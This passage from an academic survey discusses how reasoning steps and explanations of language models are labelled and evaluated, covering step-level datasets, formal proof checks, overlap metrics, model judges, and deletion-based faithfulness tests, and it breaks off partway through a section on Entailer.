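In PRMBench, another successor, a language model inserts chosen kinds of errors into correct solutions from PRM800K, and people check the results. The kind of error is therefore known in advance, but inserted errors may not resemble those that models make on their own.

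*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to natural errors and labels the first one in each of 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. Three annotators worked on each solution, and when they disagreed, they read each other's reasons and could change their minds. The researchers discarded about 15% of solutions, and all three annotators agreed on 76% of the rest, apparently counting agreement reached after these exchanges.

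They also recorded the types of error. Nearly half of the errors in chemistry were miscalculations, while the most common type in biology was false background knowledge. Models were clearly worse at finding these errors than at finding errors in mathematics. General language models tended to report errors that did not exist, while process reward models tended to miss real ones.

The table summarises the datasets with labels from people.

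| Dataset | Labellers | What they labelled | Size | Agreement or check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Trained labellers | Each step up to the first negative one | About 800,000 steps | 75% match with researchers to qualify |
| ProcessBench | Doctoral-level mathematicians | Position of the first error | 3,400 solutions | Three matching answers from at most five people |
| REVEAL | 13 annotators, five per item | Relevance, factual support and logic of each step | 3,360 steps | 0.49 for facts, 0.46 for logic |
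| Hard2Verify | Mathematicians, mostly with graduate degrees | Every step, with later steps failing if they rest on an error | 1,860 steps | Three rounds of review |
| LSR-Ben | Graduates, three per solution | Position and type of the first error | 3,595 solutions | All three agreed on 76% |

### Labels from models

Experts are too expensive for very large training sets, so researchers also use models to produce the labels. Math-Shepherd, an early and influential method, has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right final answer. This measures the chance of success from that step, which can be high even if the step is wrong. For example, a capable model might correct the false step "a child pays £4" and still reach £48, so the step would get a good score.

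Zheng and colleagues add that the result depends on which model writes the continuations, and that models often reach right answers through faulty steps. The Math-Shepherd reward model scored 31.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K. The two models differ in more than their training labels, but *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low ProcessBench score for a model trained on automatically derived labels.

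A language model can also be used to label each step. *ScalePRM* (2025) aims to do this without human labels or known answers. The quality of such labels varies with the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers models that search for information before they answer. Its researchers labelled 50 chains themselves and agreed with the labelling model on 84% of steps. In a second check, a frontier model agreed closely with the labelling model on answers (0.82, where 0 is chance), but hardly at all on intermediate reasoning (0.12). The labels for reasoning steps depended on whether a passage added "new useful information", which is a matter of opinion. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, but they are the most like an explanation.

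In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, two language models label every step, and people review the labels, checking more closely where the models disagree. Two human annotators agreed on over 95% of error positions in an audit sample. That is high for this kind of work, but it does not measure how often both models made the same mistake.

### Proofs that a program can check

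If a program generates the problem, a program can also determine whether every reasoning step is correct. ProofWriter, which Oyvind Tafjord, Bhavana Dalvi Mishra and Peter Clark introduced in 2020, builds on the RuleTaker problems about cats and rabbits described earlier. A program generates facts and rules in simple English, derives conclusions from them, and stores the proof. Another program can then check that each step uses only available facts and that the rule yields the stated conclusion.

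Abulhair Saparov and He He designed PrOntoQA in 2022 to check the reasoning that language models write. Many of its problems use invented words so that a model cannot rely on world knowledge. For example, a model might be given that every wumpus is a tumpus, that no tumpus is shy, and that Alex is a wumpus, and then be asked whether Alex is shy. The proof has two steps: Alex is a tumpus, and therefore Alex is not shy. The sentences follow a small grammar, so a program can translate a model's reasoning chain back into logic and test each step.

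This makes it possible to separate a false step from a useless one. If another rule makes every wumpus a dumpus, then "Alex is a dumpus" is a valid step but does not help answer the question. Saparov and He found that the models of the time mostly made valid individual steps, but had trouble choosing the right step when several valid ones were available. Human labels such as "neutral" and "OK" are meant to mark the same difference, but leave much more room for disagreement.

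Researchers have since used mechanical checks to produce training data. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes turning each step of a model's solution into a separate logical claim and passing it to Z3, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together. A step is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. Z3's result is reliable for the logical claim, but the claim also has to match what the model wrote, which is much easier to ensure for sentences about invented creatures such as wumpuses than for ordinary prose.

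The stored proofs in ProofWriter and PrOntoQA are unusual among gold explanations because the program that generated each problem also generated its label. The proof therefore shows how the label follows from the rules, without relying on an annotator's guess. Like a human explanation, though, it does not show how a language model reached the same label.

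## What agreement with a human explanation measures

Step labels record direct judgments of reasoning. Most other explanation datasets support only the indirect comparison that Wiegreffe and Marasović describe, in which a closer match with the gold explanation counts as greater plausibility. Faithfulness needs other tests, such as deleting the highlighted words. Measuring plausibility this way assumes that the gold explanation is good, that no equally good explanation looks very different, and that better explanations score higher. Each assumption fails often enough to matter, though not equally for every form of explanation.

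### How the scores work

The usual score for highlights is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's marked words that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the words the annotator marked that the model also marked. EvalxNLP also has a version that counts a match when two highlights overlap by more than half.

Free text can be compared in more ways. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and word sequences that two texts share. BERTScore and BLEURT use a language model to compare meaning, so a paraphrase can also score well. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) uses BARTScore to compare the model's explanation with the human one in both directions, and treats their similarity as a measure of plausibility.

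Researchers can also ask people to rate the explanations. Camburu and colleagues gave an e-SNLI explanation k/n of a point if it mentioned k of the n arguments it needed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), annotators rate from 1 to 7 whether an explanation covers the important points, avoids redundancy, and is consistent with the input and the predicted label. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers now ask a language model, called a model judge, similar questions.

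The race dog example shows how word overlap can mislead. The gold explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", has nine words. The table shows how two invented alternatives score against it.

| Explanation | Words | Words shared with gold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog cannot run at home while it is competing. | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| A race track is usually in someone's yard. | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

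The first alternative is a reasonable explanation of the contradiction, but it shares only the word "is" with the gold explanation. The second is false and gives no reason for a contradiction, yet it scores 0.94 because it differs from the gold explanation only by the word "not". ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of shared words in the same order, gives the same two scores if precision and recall count equally.

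Scores for entailment trees have several parts. For EntailmentBank, Dalvi and colleagues first pair each intermediate conclusion in the model's tree with the gold conclusion that rests on the most similar set of starting facts. They then calculate four scores:

- The leaf score is the F1 for the starting facts.
- The step score is the F1 for the steps, where a step counts only if it combines exactly the same statements as a gold step.
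- The intermediate score is the F1 for the written conclusions, where a conclusion counts if its BLEURT similarity to the gold one is above 0.28.
- The overall score is 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

In the easiest version of the task, the model receives exactly the starting facts of the gold tree and only has to arrange them. A fine-tuned T5 model scored 99.0 out of 100 for leaves, 51.5 for steps and 71.2 for intermediate conclusions, and 35.3% of its trees matched the gold tree completely. When the model had to find the facts in the whole collection, only 2.9% of its trees matched completely.

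Saha and colleagues score models in stages on ExplaGraphs, the debate dataset whose graphs connect an argument to a belief. A graph counts as structurally correct if the model predicted the right stance and the graph meets most of the formal conditions that the annotators' browser enforced, such as having no loops. To estimate semantic correctness, a trained classifier then takes the belief and the graph as input and labels the graph as supporting the belief, countering it or making no sense. Its labels matched those of human verifiers 68% of the time.

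Saha and colleagues also compare each graph with the gold one using graph edit distance. It counts the concepts and edges that someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one graph into the other, scaled so that 0 means identical and 1 is the maximum. Graphs that failed an earlier stage automatically get a distance of 1.

### Whether the gold explanation is valid

*Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas, 2021) checks whether gold explanations prove their answers. The study sampled explanations from WorldTree, QASC and e-SNLI, using only the entailment pairs from e-SNLI because the hypothesis is meant to follow from the premise only in those pairs.

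They first rewrote each item as an argument. For e-SNLI, the premise and the explanation became the argument's premises, and the hypothesis became its conclusion. For the science questions, the explanation and any background in the question became the premises, and the question combined with its correct answer became the conclusion. They then translated these sentences into formal logic. An annotator decided whether the conclusion followed and assigned the argument to one of five classes.

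In one WorldTree question, the task is to pick the bean plant trait that changes in the environment do not affect. The answer is seed type. According to the explanation, seed type is an inherited characteristic, inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. These facts do not rule out that the environment also affects inherited characteristics, so the argument works only if the last fact means that the environment affects only acquired ones. Valentino and colleagues allowed that reading but still classified the argument as missing a plausible premise. The explanation is about the environment, the question is about changes in the environment, and no fact connects the two.

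The table gives the share of explanations in each class, in per cent.

| Class | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, with every premise needed | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.4 |
| Valid, with redundant premises | 26.5 | 7.8 | 31.4 |
| Invalid, missing a plausible premise | 38.8 | 21.6 | 17.6 |
| Invalid, with a logical error | 6.1 | 17.6 | 9.8 |
| Invalid, no discernible argument | 16.3 | 35.3 | 9.8 |
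| All invalid | 61.2 | 74.5 | 37.3 |

On average across the datasets, 57.66% of the explanations were invalid. The paper's text gives 62.74% for QASC, but the rows in its table add up to 74.5%. The figures are rough, because two annotators chose the same class only 70% to 75% of the time. The paper reports a sample of 100 explanations per dataset, but the percentages correspond to whole numbers of explanations out of 49 or 51. If the samples were that small, the margin of error for WorldTree would be about 14 percentage points either way.

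Formal validity is also a stricter standard than plausibility. Few readers would reject the bean plant explanation because it doesn't connect the environment with changes in it. The last two invalid classes are more serious, and together they account for about a fifth of the explanations in WorldTree and e-SNLI and just over half of those in QASC. In one QASC item, the question is which group of animals chordates belong to, and the answer is vertebrates. The explanation is that chordates and vertebrates both have a closed circulatory system. But two groups can share a feature without one belonging to the other, and in biology vertebrates are a subgroup of chordates, not the reverse.

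Valid explanations can also be poor. The redundant ones in e-SNLI often repeat the conclusion, as in "People are bandaging an injured head wound" for the hypothesis that people are bandaging an injured head. Some science questions had more than one plausible answer, and their explanations did nothing to rule out the alternatives. The annotators found this problem in 26.5% of the WorldTree sample and 49.0% of the QASC sample.

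A model trained or scored on such explanations gets credit for reproducing their faults. For example, to get full marks on some CoS-E questions, a model would have to write "rivers flow trough valleys", with the misspelling. When the gold explanation has gaps, a model loses credit for filling them. Adding the missing premise to the bean plant explanation improves the argument but lowers the model's precision, because the extra premise has no match in the gold explanation.

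Tan doubts that more careful annotation would fully solve this, because people can often predict things they can't explain. In an example he takes from the philosopher Robert Wilson and the psychologist Frank Keil, most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the ignition switch, but few can explain in detail why it does. Someone who could explain it could probably also predict what would happen if part of the engine were missing. Labelling a dataset requires only the ability to predict. In another of Tan's examples, people know that they should not slap a stranger, but may be unable to use a moral theory to explain why.

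Tan adds that people may not be good at some prediction tasks. The popularity of a tweet, for example, depends on what other people do, so a model may find patterns that no annotator would recognise. Most explanation datasets instead cover tasks like natural language inference, where the labels come from human judgement.

Tan argues that even when people can give a valid reason, their explanation is necessarily incomplete, because nobody writes out every deduction from a set of axioms. For a simple inference pair, they may just repeat the hypothesis. The missing premises in WorldTree and the repeated conclusions in e-SNLI fit this description. Tan still considers incomplete explanations useful, and recommends studying which parts of a mechanism people find most salient. Salience may matter most for plausibility, since it indicates what people think a reader needs to hear. But overlap scores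 still count anything the annotator left out as an error.

### Whether it is the only good explanation

The e-SNLI test set has three explanations per pair, so Camburu and colleagues could compare human explanations with each other. The third explanation had a BLEU score of 22.51 out of 100 against the first two. Their jointly trained model scored 22.40 against the same two references, although only 34.68% of its explanations were correct.

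Their two models that explain before predicting had BLEU scores of 24.14 and 27.58, and 49.8% and 64.27% of their explanations, respectively, were correct. BLEU therefore ranked the three models in the right order. But the best model also scored higher than a human annotator, even though about a third of its explanations were wrong. Camburu and colleagues decided BLEU was unreliable for this task and graded the explanations by hand.

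Dalvi and colleagues treated the gold tree and reordered versions of it as the only valid answers, a deliberate approximation that allowed automatic scoring. They reasoned that a model given the gold tree's facts, with or without some irrelevant ones, probably couldn't build a different valid tree. For the task that uses the whole collection, they removed facts similar to the gold ones.

These measures limit which facts a model can use but not how it combines them. The alternative chocolate tree described earlier is valid and has a leaf score of 100%, but its step score is 0% because none of its steps combines exactly the same statements as a gold step. Splitting a three-fact step into two has the same effect. When the researchers judged 50 trees from the easiest task themselves, they considered 58% entirely correct, compared with about 35% by the automatic score.

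Graphs have the same problem. Saha and colleagues scored the human-written ExplaGraphs graphs as if a model had produced them, to find the best result a model could be expected to achieve, and reported an average edit distance of 0.38. About 9% of these items failed the stance stage and so got the maximum distance of 1. Without them, the average is about 0.32, which presumably reflects how much two people's graphs for the same item differ.

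One of their T5 models had an overall distance of 0.71, but 61.3% of its outputs had failed an earlier stage. By the same calculation, the remaining graphs had an average distance of about 0.25, so they were closer to the gold graphs than people's graphs were to each other. Yet human verifiers accepted only 10.5% of the model's graphs as semantically correct, compared with 80.3% of the human-written ones. The model's graphs were small and mostly reused concepts from the belief and the argument, some of which every gold graph has to contain. The model may also have had two gold graphs to match, while each human graph had only one. Even so, edit distance seems to be a very weak indicator of whether a well-formed graph makes sense.

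*On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (Peter Jansen and colleagues, 2021) makes the most thorough comparison of automatic scores with expert judgement. One of its WorldTree questions asks what will most likely happen when people clear trees from the land, and the answer is soil erosion. The gold explanation is that trees are plants, plants have roots, roots inhibit soil erosion, and removing an inhibitor causes the process it inhibited to happen. A model's explanation was that tree roots decrease soil erosion, clearing a forest means cutting down trees, and erosion increases with deforestation. The model's explanation is at least as clear, but it received an automatic score of zero because it shares no facts with the gold explanation.

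To find out how often this happens, the researchers had science teachers rate facts for each WorldTree question. Two language models shortlisted about 29 facts per question, and two teachers independently rated each fact from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (addresses the core topic). The teachers considered 98.5% of the gold facts relevant, but they also found 80,600 relevant facts that were not in the gold explanations, about 18 per question. About ten of these per question were important or core facts, while the average gold explanation has only six facts.

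Using these ratings changed which model scored higher. In a test of how well models rank relevant facts, RoBERTa scored 0.57 and TFR-BERT scored 0.49 against the gold explanations. When every fact rated important or higher counted as correct, TFR-BERT scored slightly higher, with 0.63 to RoBERTa's 0.61. TFR-BERT had been trained on the teachers' ratings and RoBERTa on the gold explanations, so each outscored the other on the standard it was trained on.

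Jansen and colleagues then compared whole explanations from three models for 50 questions. One model generated the facts as text, TFR-BERT selected the eight highest-ranked facts, and the third filled in prepared patterns of facts called schemas. An explanation was relevant to the extent that its facts bore on the question. For the automatic completeness score, it had to include every gold fact that the teachers rated important or higher. Human judges instead assessed completeness by whether the facts formed a chain from question to answer without significant gaps.

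| Model | Relevance, automatic | Relevance, judged | Completeness, automatic | Completeness, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| TFR-BERT | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Schemas | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

The automatic scores understated the completeness of every model by at least half. The size of the error varied between models, so the scores were also unreliable for comparing them. The schema model appeared twice as complete as the text generator when the two were in fact equal, and its rank for relevance went from first to last. One of the researchers made the initial judgements of completeness, which could have introduced bias, but a teacher agreed with 89% of them.

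Jansen and colleagues expect the problem to grow with the size of the explanation, because smaller and more numerous facts can combine in more ways. A two-fact QASC chain should therefore be less affected than a WorldTree explanation, and a highlight in a short sentence even less. Consistent with this, *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which studies explanations across languages, found a correlation of 0.67 between overlap with human highlights and people's plausibility ratings. It concludes that overlap can stand in for perceived plausibility but cannot completely replace human evaluation.

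### Whether the scores follow quality

Word-overlap measures work poorly on free text. *Rank, Don't Generate* (2026), a paper on explaining recommendations to users, summarises earlier findings that BLEU and ROUGE correlate only weakly with human judgement and mainly reward similar style. Measures that compare meaning handle paraphrase better, but a text can be similar in meaning to the reference and still conflict with the evidence.

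*The Oracle and The Prism* (2025) gives an example in which the gold explanation is false. The explanation recommends *Back to the Future* as a film based on *The Wizard of Oz* and influenced by *The Phantom Menace*, which came out 14 years later. A model's output with similar phrasing and errors got a high ROUGE-L score. Another explanation, which correctly described the film as a classic 1980s science-fiction adventure similar to others the user had watched, scored low.

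Which model ranks first can also depend on the measure. For *Vichara* (2026), a system that predicts and explains the outcome of Indian court appeals, legal experts rated 25 explanations from each of four models for clarity, usefulness and how well they linked their points. The experts preferred GPT-4o-mini, but Qwen2.5-7B did best on the automatic measures. This is an especially hard test for overlap scores because the system's explanations have a different form from the gold ones, but the same difficulty arises with any model that explains in its own way.

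The results for single sentences are better. Dalvi and colleagues compared BLEURT with 300 similarity ratings they had made by hand and found a correlation of 0.67. But they rated only whether two short conclusions meant the same thing, which is easier to judge than whether an explanation is good.

Model judges do not require an explanation to match any particular wording, so they avoid the fault in the race dog example. *XAI-Arena* (2026) reports that studies in several fields, including summarisation and feedback to students, found moderate to strong correlations between model and human judgements, but that the results depend on the judge and the wording of the prompt.

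The evidence from explanations is mixed. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) had 12 people and three model judges assess 24 explanations of software failures. The judges largely agreed with people about whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a repair, but they passed about 90% of the explanations on brevity, while people passed 58%. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether highlights from 30 human rights cases supported the outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 is chance, and the sample was too small for those figures to be reliable.

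Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that human raters disagreed much more than model judges did, but both gave higher ratings to longer explanations, with a correlation between rating and word count of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models. The longer explanations may have been better, since they can include more detail. But if both groups simply like length, agreement between them is weak evidence that either has recognised a good explanation.

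*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested model judges against a more definite standard than human opinion. A system had denied requests, each for more than one reason, and language models explained the denials. An explanation works if changing exactly the facts it names would get the request allowed. Three model judges each rated 2,800 explanations from 20 models.

The judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether the stated reasons were true. But these ratings hardly separated explanations that worked from those that did not. The chance that a working explanation had the higher rating was between 0.56 and 0.62, where guessing would give 0.5. This is probably because an explanation can give one true reason for the denial and leave out another. When the researchers asked one of the judges directly whether the changes would get the request allowed, that chance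 was 0.97.

That judge's rating of overall quality separated the explanations better when it followed the question about the outcome (a score of 0.94) than when the researchers asked for it alone (0.89). As with the proxy questions that annotators answer, a researcher who wants to know whether an explanation works has to ask exactly that, because even a similar question such as "Are the reasons correct?" produces a nearly useless score.

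Human raters also disagree with each other. *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?* (2022) had crowdworkers judge explanations of pronoun-like puzzles similar to those in WinoWhy. Their agreement, where 0 is chance, was above 0.6 for grammar. For whether an explanation supported the answer, it was only 0.51 on easy questions and 0.43 on hard ones. We can't expect an automatic score to correlate perfectly with ratings this inconsistent.

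### Alternatives to a single reference

The simplest remedy is to collect several gold explanations. R4C scores a model's derivation against the best match among three gold derivations. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting several explanations when a task is subjective or has more than one correct explanation, because a model may otherwise lose points for a plausible answer. They add that low agreement between explanations that people find plausible is also informative, because it shows how much good explanations vary.

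Adding more references makes valid alternatives more likely to score well, but it doesn't lower the scores of false explanations that resemble a gold one. If the race dog item also had a gold explanation about competing, the first alternative in the table would score higher, but the false sentence about race tracks would still score 0.94. Jansen and colleagues also doubt that anyone could list all the good explanations when each contains more than two or three facts.

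They tried graded ratings of single facts instead, which allow a model to assemble an explanation that nobody has written before. The ratings helped, but the automatic score still underestimated relevance by up to 29 percentage points, partly because some facts the models used had never been on the teachers' shortlist. The teachers gave the same rating 61% of the time (0.46 after correcting for chance), though most disagreements were by a single point. Some preferred minimal explanations and others wanted more detail, and the teachers found it hard to judge a fact without seeing the rest of the explanation.

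Researchers can also score an explanation without comparing it to a gold one. TIGERScore, which *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* uses alongside BARTScore, is a language model trained to find errors in a text. It deducts between half a point and five points for each error, so an explanation with no detected errors scores 0. This removes the penalty for unusual wording, but the score depends on how well the model spots mistakes. The ExplaGraphs classifier for semantic correctness does not need a gold graph either, but its judgments differed from people's about a third of the time.

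When an explanation is meant to prove something, a program can do part of the work that Valentino and colleagues did by hand. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024), a language model translates the explanation into logic, and a theorem prover checks whether the hypothesis follows. If it does not, the model uses the prover's feedback to revise the explanation. With up to ten rounds of revision, GPT-4 improved the validity of explanations by 48% on e-SNLI, 43% on QASC and 35% on WorldTree. Some explanations failed at first only because the translation had syntax errors, so an "invalid" result does not always mean that the explanation is flawed.

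*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) gives an example of an explanation that passes the prover and one that fails. "A violin is an instrument" passes as an explanation of why a woman playing the violin is playing an instrument. A QASC explanation fails to prove that some viruses have a coating of phospholipids. It mentions an envelope of phospholipids and proteins and states that proteins coat a virus, but it doesn't state that the envelope is a coating. Many readers would still accept it. The prover would also accept an explanation that merely repeats the hypothesis, because a statement always follows from itself.

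## Whether human explanations can test faithfulness

Overlap scores, human ratings and theorem provers all assess the text of an explanation without any information about the model that produced it. That is acceptable for plausibility, which depends on the reader. For faithfulness it is a serious problem, for three reasons:

1. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and the process by which one particular model reached its output.
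2. The annotator wrote the gold explanation without that model, so the text would be the same whatever the model did.
3. An agreement score depends only on the gold explanation and the model's explanation.

Two models that give the same explanation get the same score when it is compared with a gold explanation, even if it accurately describes only one model's process. Agreement with a gold explanation therefore gives no direct information about a model's process. It could be indirect evidence if models that explain like people also tend to decide like people, but someone would have to show that they do.

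Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using any human judgement of explanations to test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also advise against using gold labels, because researchers need to explain a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Gold explanations are even less suitable, because a faithful explanation of a mistake would not match them. Suppose a model labels the race dog pair "entailment" because both sentences mention a white race dog. A faithful explanation would cite the repeated words, but the gold explanation argues for "contradiction", so the model's explanation could match it only by being unfaithful.

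### Two models with the same explanation

Now suppose two models both label the pair "contradiction" and write "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." The first model compares where the dog runs in the premise with where it runs in the hypothesis. The second, like the model imagined earlier, reacts only to a word in the hypothesis, in this case the "around" in "around his yard".

Both models' explanations match the gold explanation word for word, so both get full marks for overlap. A human rater or a model judge has no basis for telling them apart either, because they are identical. Yet only the first model did what the explanation describes.

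Correcting or adding gold explanations would not change this, because the two models' sentences would still be identical. If the second model's explanation accurately stated that the model had reacted to "around", its score would fall to almost zero. A researcher who used agreement to choose between the two versions of that explanation would therefore pick the misleading one.

The researcher could distinguish the two models by replacing "around" with "in" and seeing which model changes its answer. This requires a second input and the models' answers to it, but no gold explanation. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of faithfulness assume that two models reason in the same way if and only if they make the same predictions. Even if that is true over all possible inputs, two models can give the same answer for a single pair of sentences while reasoning differently, and a gold explanation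 concerns only a single pair.

### Why highlights can still be tested

A highlight is different from a sentence because it consists of words in the input, which a researcher can delete. If a model really relied on the highlighted words, its answer should survive when only those words remain, and change when they are gone. The two properties described earlier, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can then become numbers. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, define them as follows:

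sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(highlight only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without highlight))

Here p is the probability the model gives to the label it chose for the full text. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a faithful highlight should score high on both. Other researchers leave out the "1 −", so a sufficient highlight scores near zero.

In the race dog example, suppose both models give "contradiction" a probability of 0.94 and both highlight "track" and "yard". The table shows invented results for these highlights and for the highlight the second model should have given.

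| Model and highlight | p, highlight only | p, without highlight | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 with human highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: "track", "yard" | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Second: "track", "yard" | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Second: "around" | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0 |

The second model's first highlight matches the human one exactly, but deleting those words barely changes its answer. The word "around" passes both tests even though it doesn't overlap with the human highlight. The calculation for every column except the last uses only the model's own highlight and probabilities. It needs no human annotation or correct label, so it also works when the model's answer is wrong.

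A free-text explanation does not select a part of the input to delete. A researcher could delete "track" and "yard" from the input because the explanation mentions them, but its main claim, that race tracks are not usually in yards, is not in the input. Deleting the explanation does not help if the model wrote it after choosing the label. Some structured explanations are only partly in the input. The sentence that a QED explanation selects from the passage is part of the input, while the intermediate conclusions of an entailment tree are not.

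Deletion tests also have faults. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe a text that contains the word "great" twice, with only one occurrence highlighted. A model can use either one, so deleting the highlighted word may change nothing even if the model relied on it. They therefore want comprehensive highlights for measuring faithfulness. However, a highlight that covers the whole text scores very well even though it gives the reader no information.

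The scores also depend on what a model answers when it has no information. Carton and colleagues trained a model on WikiAttack that predicts "no attack" even for an empty comment. For one harmless comment, the highlight had a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0, simply because the model's answer hardly depended on the words. They correct for this by comparing each highlight with an empty one:

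normalised sufficiency = (S − S_empty) / (1 − S_empty)

An empty highlight then scores 0, no matter how strongly the model favours one label. For the same reason, they divide comprehensiveness by its value when the whole text is deleted.

Another difficulty is that tests of this kind assume each part of the input contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg point out this assumption but do not endorse it. It clearly fails for the first model, since "track" and "yard" conflict only as a pair. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, and a deletion score is best read that way too.

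### Whether accurate models share human reasons

One could reply that accurate models have probably found the same reasons as people, because those reasons make the labels correct. Agreement with a human explanation would then be fair indirect evidence of faithfulness. Carton and colleagues tested a similar idea. They trained four kinds of model on six datasets, including e-SNLI, FEVER and WikiAttack, and measured how much each model's predictions depended on the words people had highlighted.

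RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text, was the most accurate model. But in five of the six datasets, the human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, which are much simpler. If greater accuracy brought models closer to human reasons, we would expect the highlights to be more sufficient for RoBERTa.

The comprehensiveness scores support the objection more. They were between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and very low for the simpler models, so deleting the human highlight affected the better model more. RoBERTa seems to use the words that people mark, but also to need other words.

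In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man who sits on a couch, the hypothesis has him "laying down" on it, and the annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying". The model's prediction collapsed when these two words were removed (comprehensiveness 0.999), but also when only they remained (sufficiency 0.002). Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model, which had apparently not learned that sitting and lying conflict. It may also matter that two isolated words look nothing like the sentences the model was trained on.

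They checked the effect of unfamiliar input by retraining RoBERTa on the highlighted words alone. Accuracy on highlighted words improved in four of the six datasets, and the improvement was significant for e-SNLI. The fragmentary input therefore probably caused some of the low sufficiency, so the result is weaker evidence against the model and humans sharing reasons than it first appears. However, the retrained model's ability to predict labels from the human highlights does not show that the original model did so.

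Changes during training are harder to reconcile with the objection. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after about one pass through the training data, but the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the human highlights could still change considerably, as sufficiency did for FEVER. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness did not peak when accuracy did. So, as far as these scores can measure it, two versions of one model can be equally accurate but depend on the highlighted words to different degrees.

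*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* finds similar differences between models. The study compared four transformers of roughly the same size and measured how much the probability of the correct label fell when only the human highlight remained. BERT and ModernBERT differed on the same data and highlights. BERT relied to some extent on the words outside the highlight in all the tasks. For ModernBERT, the probability rose on average when those words were removed, so they tended to hinder its predictions.

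The study also found that, contrary to its hypothesis, models did not do better on examples where the highlight alone was enough. Most of the models were correct more often in the tenth of examples where the words outside the highlight mattered most than in the tenth where they mattered least. Part of this pattern comes from the measure itself, though. A model that gets the full text wrong already gives the correct label a low probability, so that probability cannot fall far. The differences between models are better evidence, because this arithmetic does not explain why BERT and ModernBERT would rely on different words.

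An accurate model might still use human reasons on some task, but researchers could discover this only with a test that examines the model's process. They could apply such a test directly to the model's explanations, so checking whether those explanations agree with people's would add little.

### Whether training on human explanations makes models faithful

Training a model on human explanations does not ensure that it reasons as people do. The training rewards resemblance to human text, so the second model above would receive the full reward. Rewarding faithfulness would require training data with explanations known to be true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can supply these explanations, or judge faithfulness by reading, because a person would already have to understand how the model decides.

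Large language models have the same problem, even though they write more fluently. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, attribute the models' convincing explanations to training on vast amounts of human text and then on people's preferences among answers. Both kinds of training make a model's explanations sound like those of a reasonable person. Agarwal and colleagues worry that the demand for user-friendly explanations may reduce faithfulness, though they argue this without measuring it. For example, if users prefer the explanation about race tracks to one that cites the word "around", training on their preferences will favour the first, whichever one is true.

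Training can also act on the model's internal calculations instead of its text. Transformers use attention weights, which control how much information each word's representation takes from the other words. For *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, the researchers added a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_task + L_attention

The training loss has one term that penalises wrong labels and another that penalises last-layer attention weights that differ from the human highlight. This is a more serious attempt to give a model human reasons, because it changes how the model processes the input.

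The effect on label quality was uneven. Average scores improved in 6 to 8 of 14 settings, depending on the model, but many of those improvements were not consistent across repeated runs. The largest gain was for BERT at recognising arguments about topics absent from the training data, where its F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. A gain on new topics would be expected if the highlights had made BERT rely less on vocabulary specific to the training topics.

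Even there, the gain does not show that the attention weights faithfully explain the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg cite several studies that cast doubt on attention as a faithful explanation, because it is only one part of a model's calculation. Training attention to match human highlights guarantees only that the weights resemble those highlights more closely. A researcher would still have to delete the highlighted words to find out whether the answer depends on them.

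### Systems that must answer through their explanations

In some systems, the explanation determines the answer, so there is no separate process for it to describe incorrectly. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) presents a question-answering system that turns each possible answer into a statement, tries to prove every statement, and chooses the answer with the best proof.

One question asks whether a magnet will stick to a belt buckle, a wooden table, a plastic cup or a paper plate. For the statement about the buckle, Entailer generates the premises that a magnet sticks to magnetic metals and that a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic. The same model then scores how likely each premise is to be true, and whether the statement follows from them. It multiplies these scores:

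proof score = (product of premise scores) × step score

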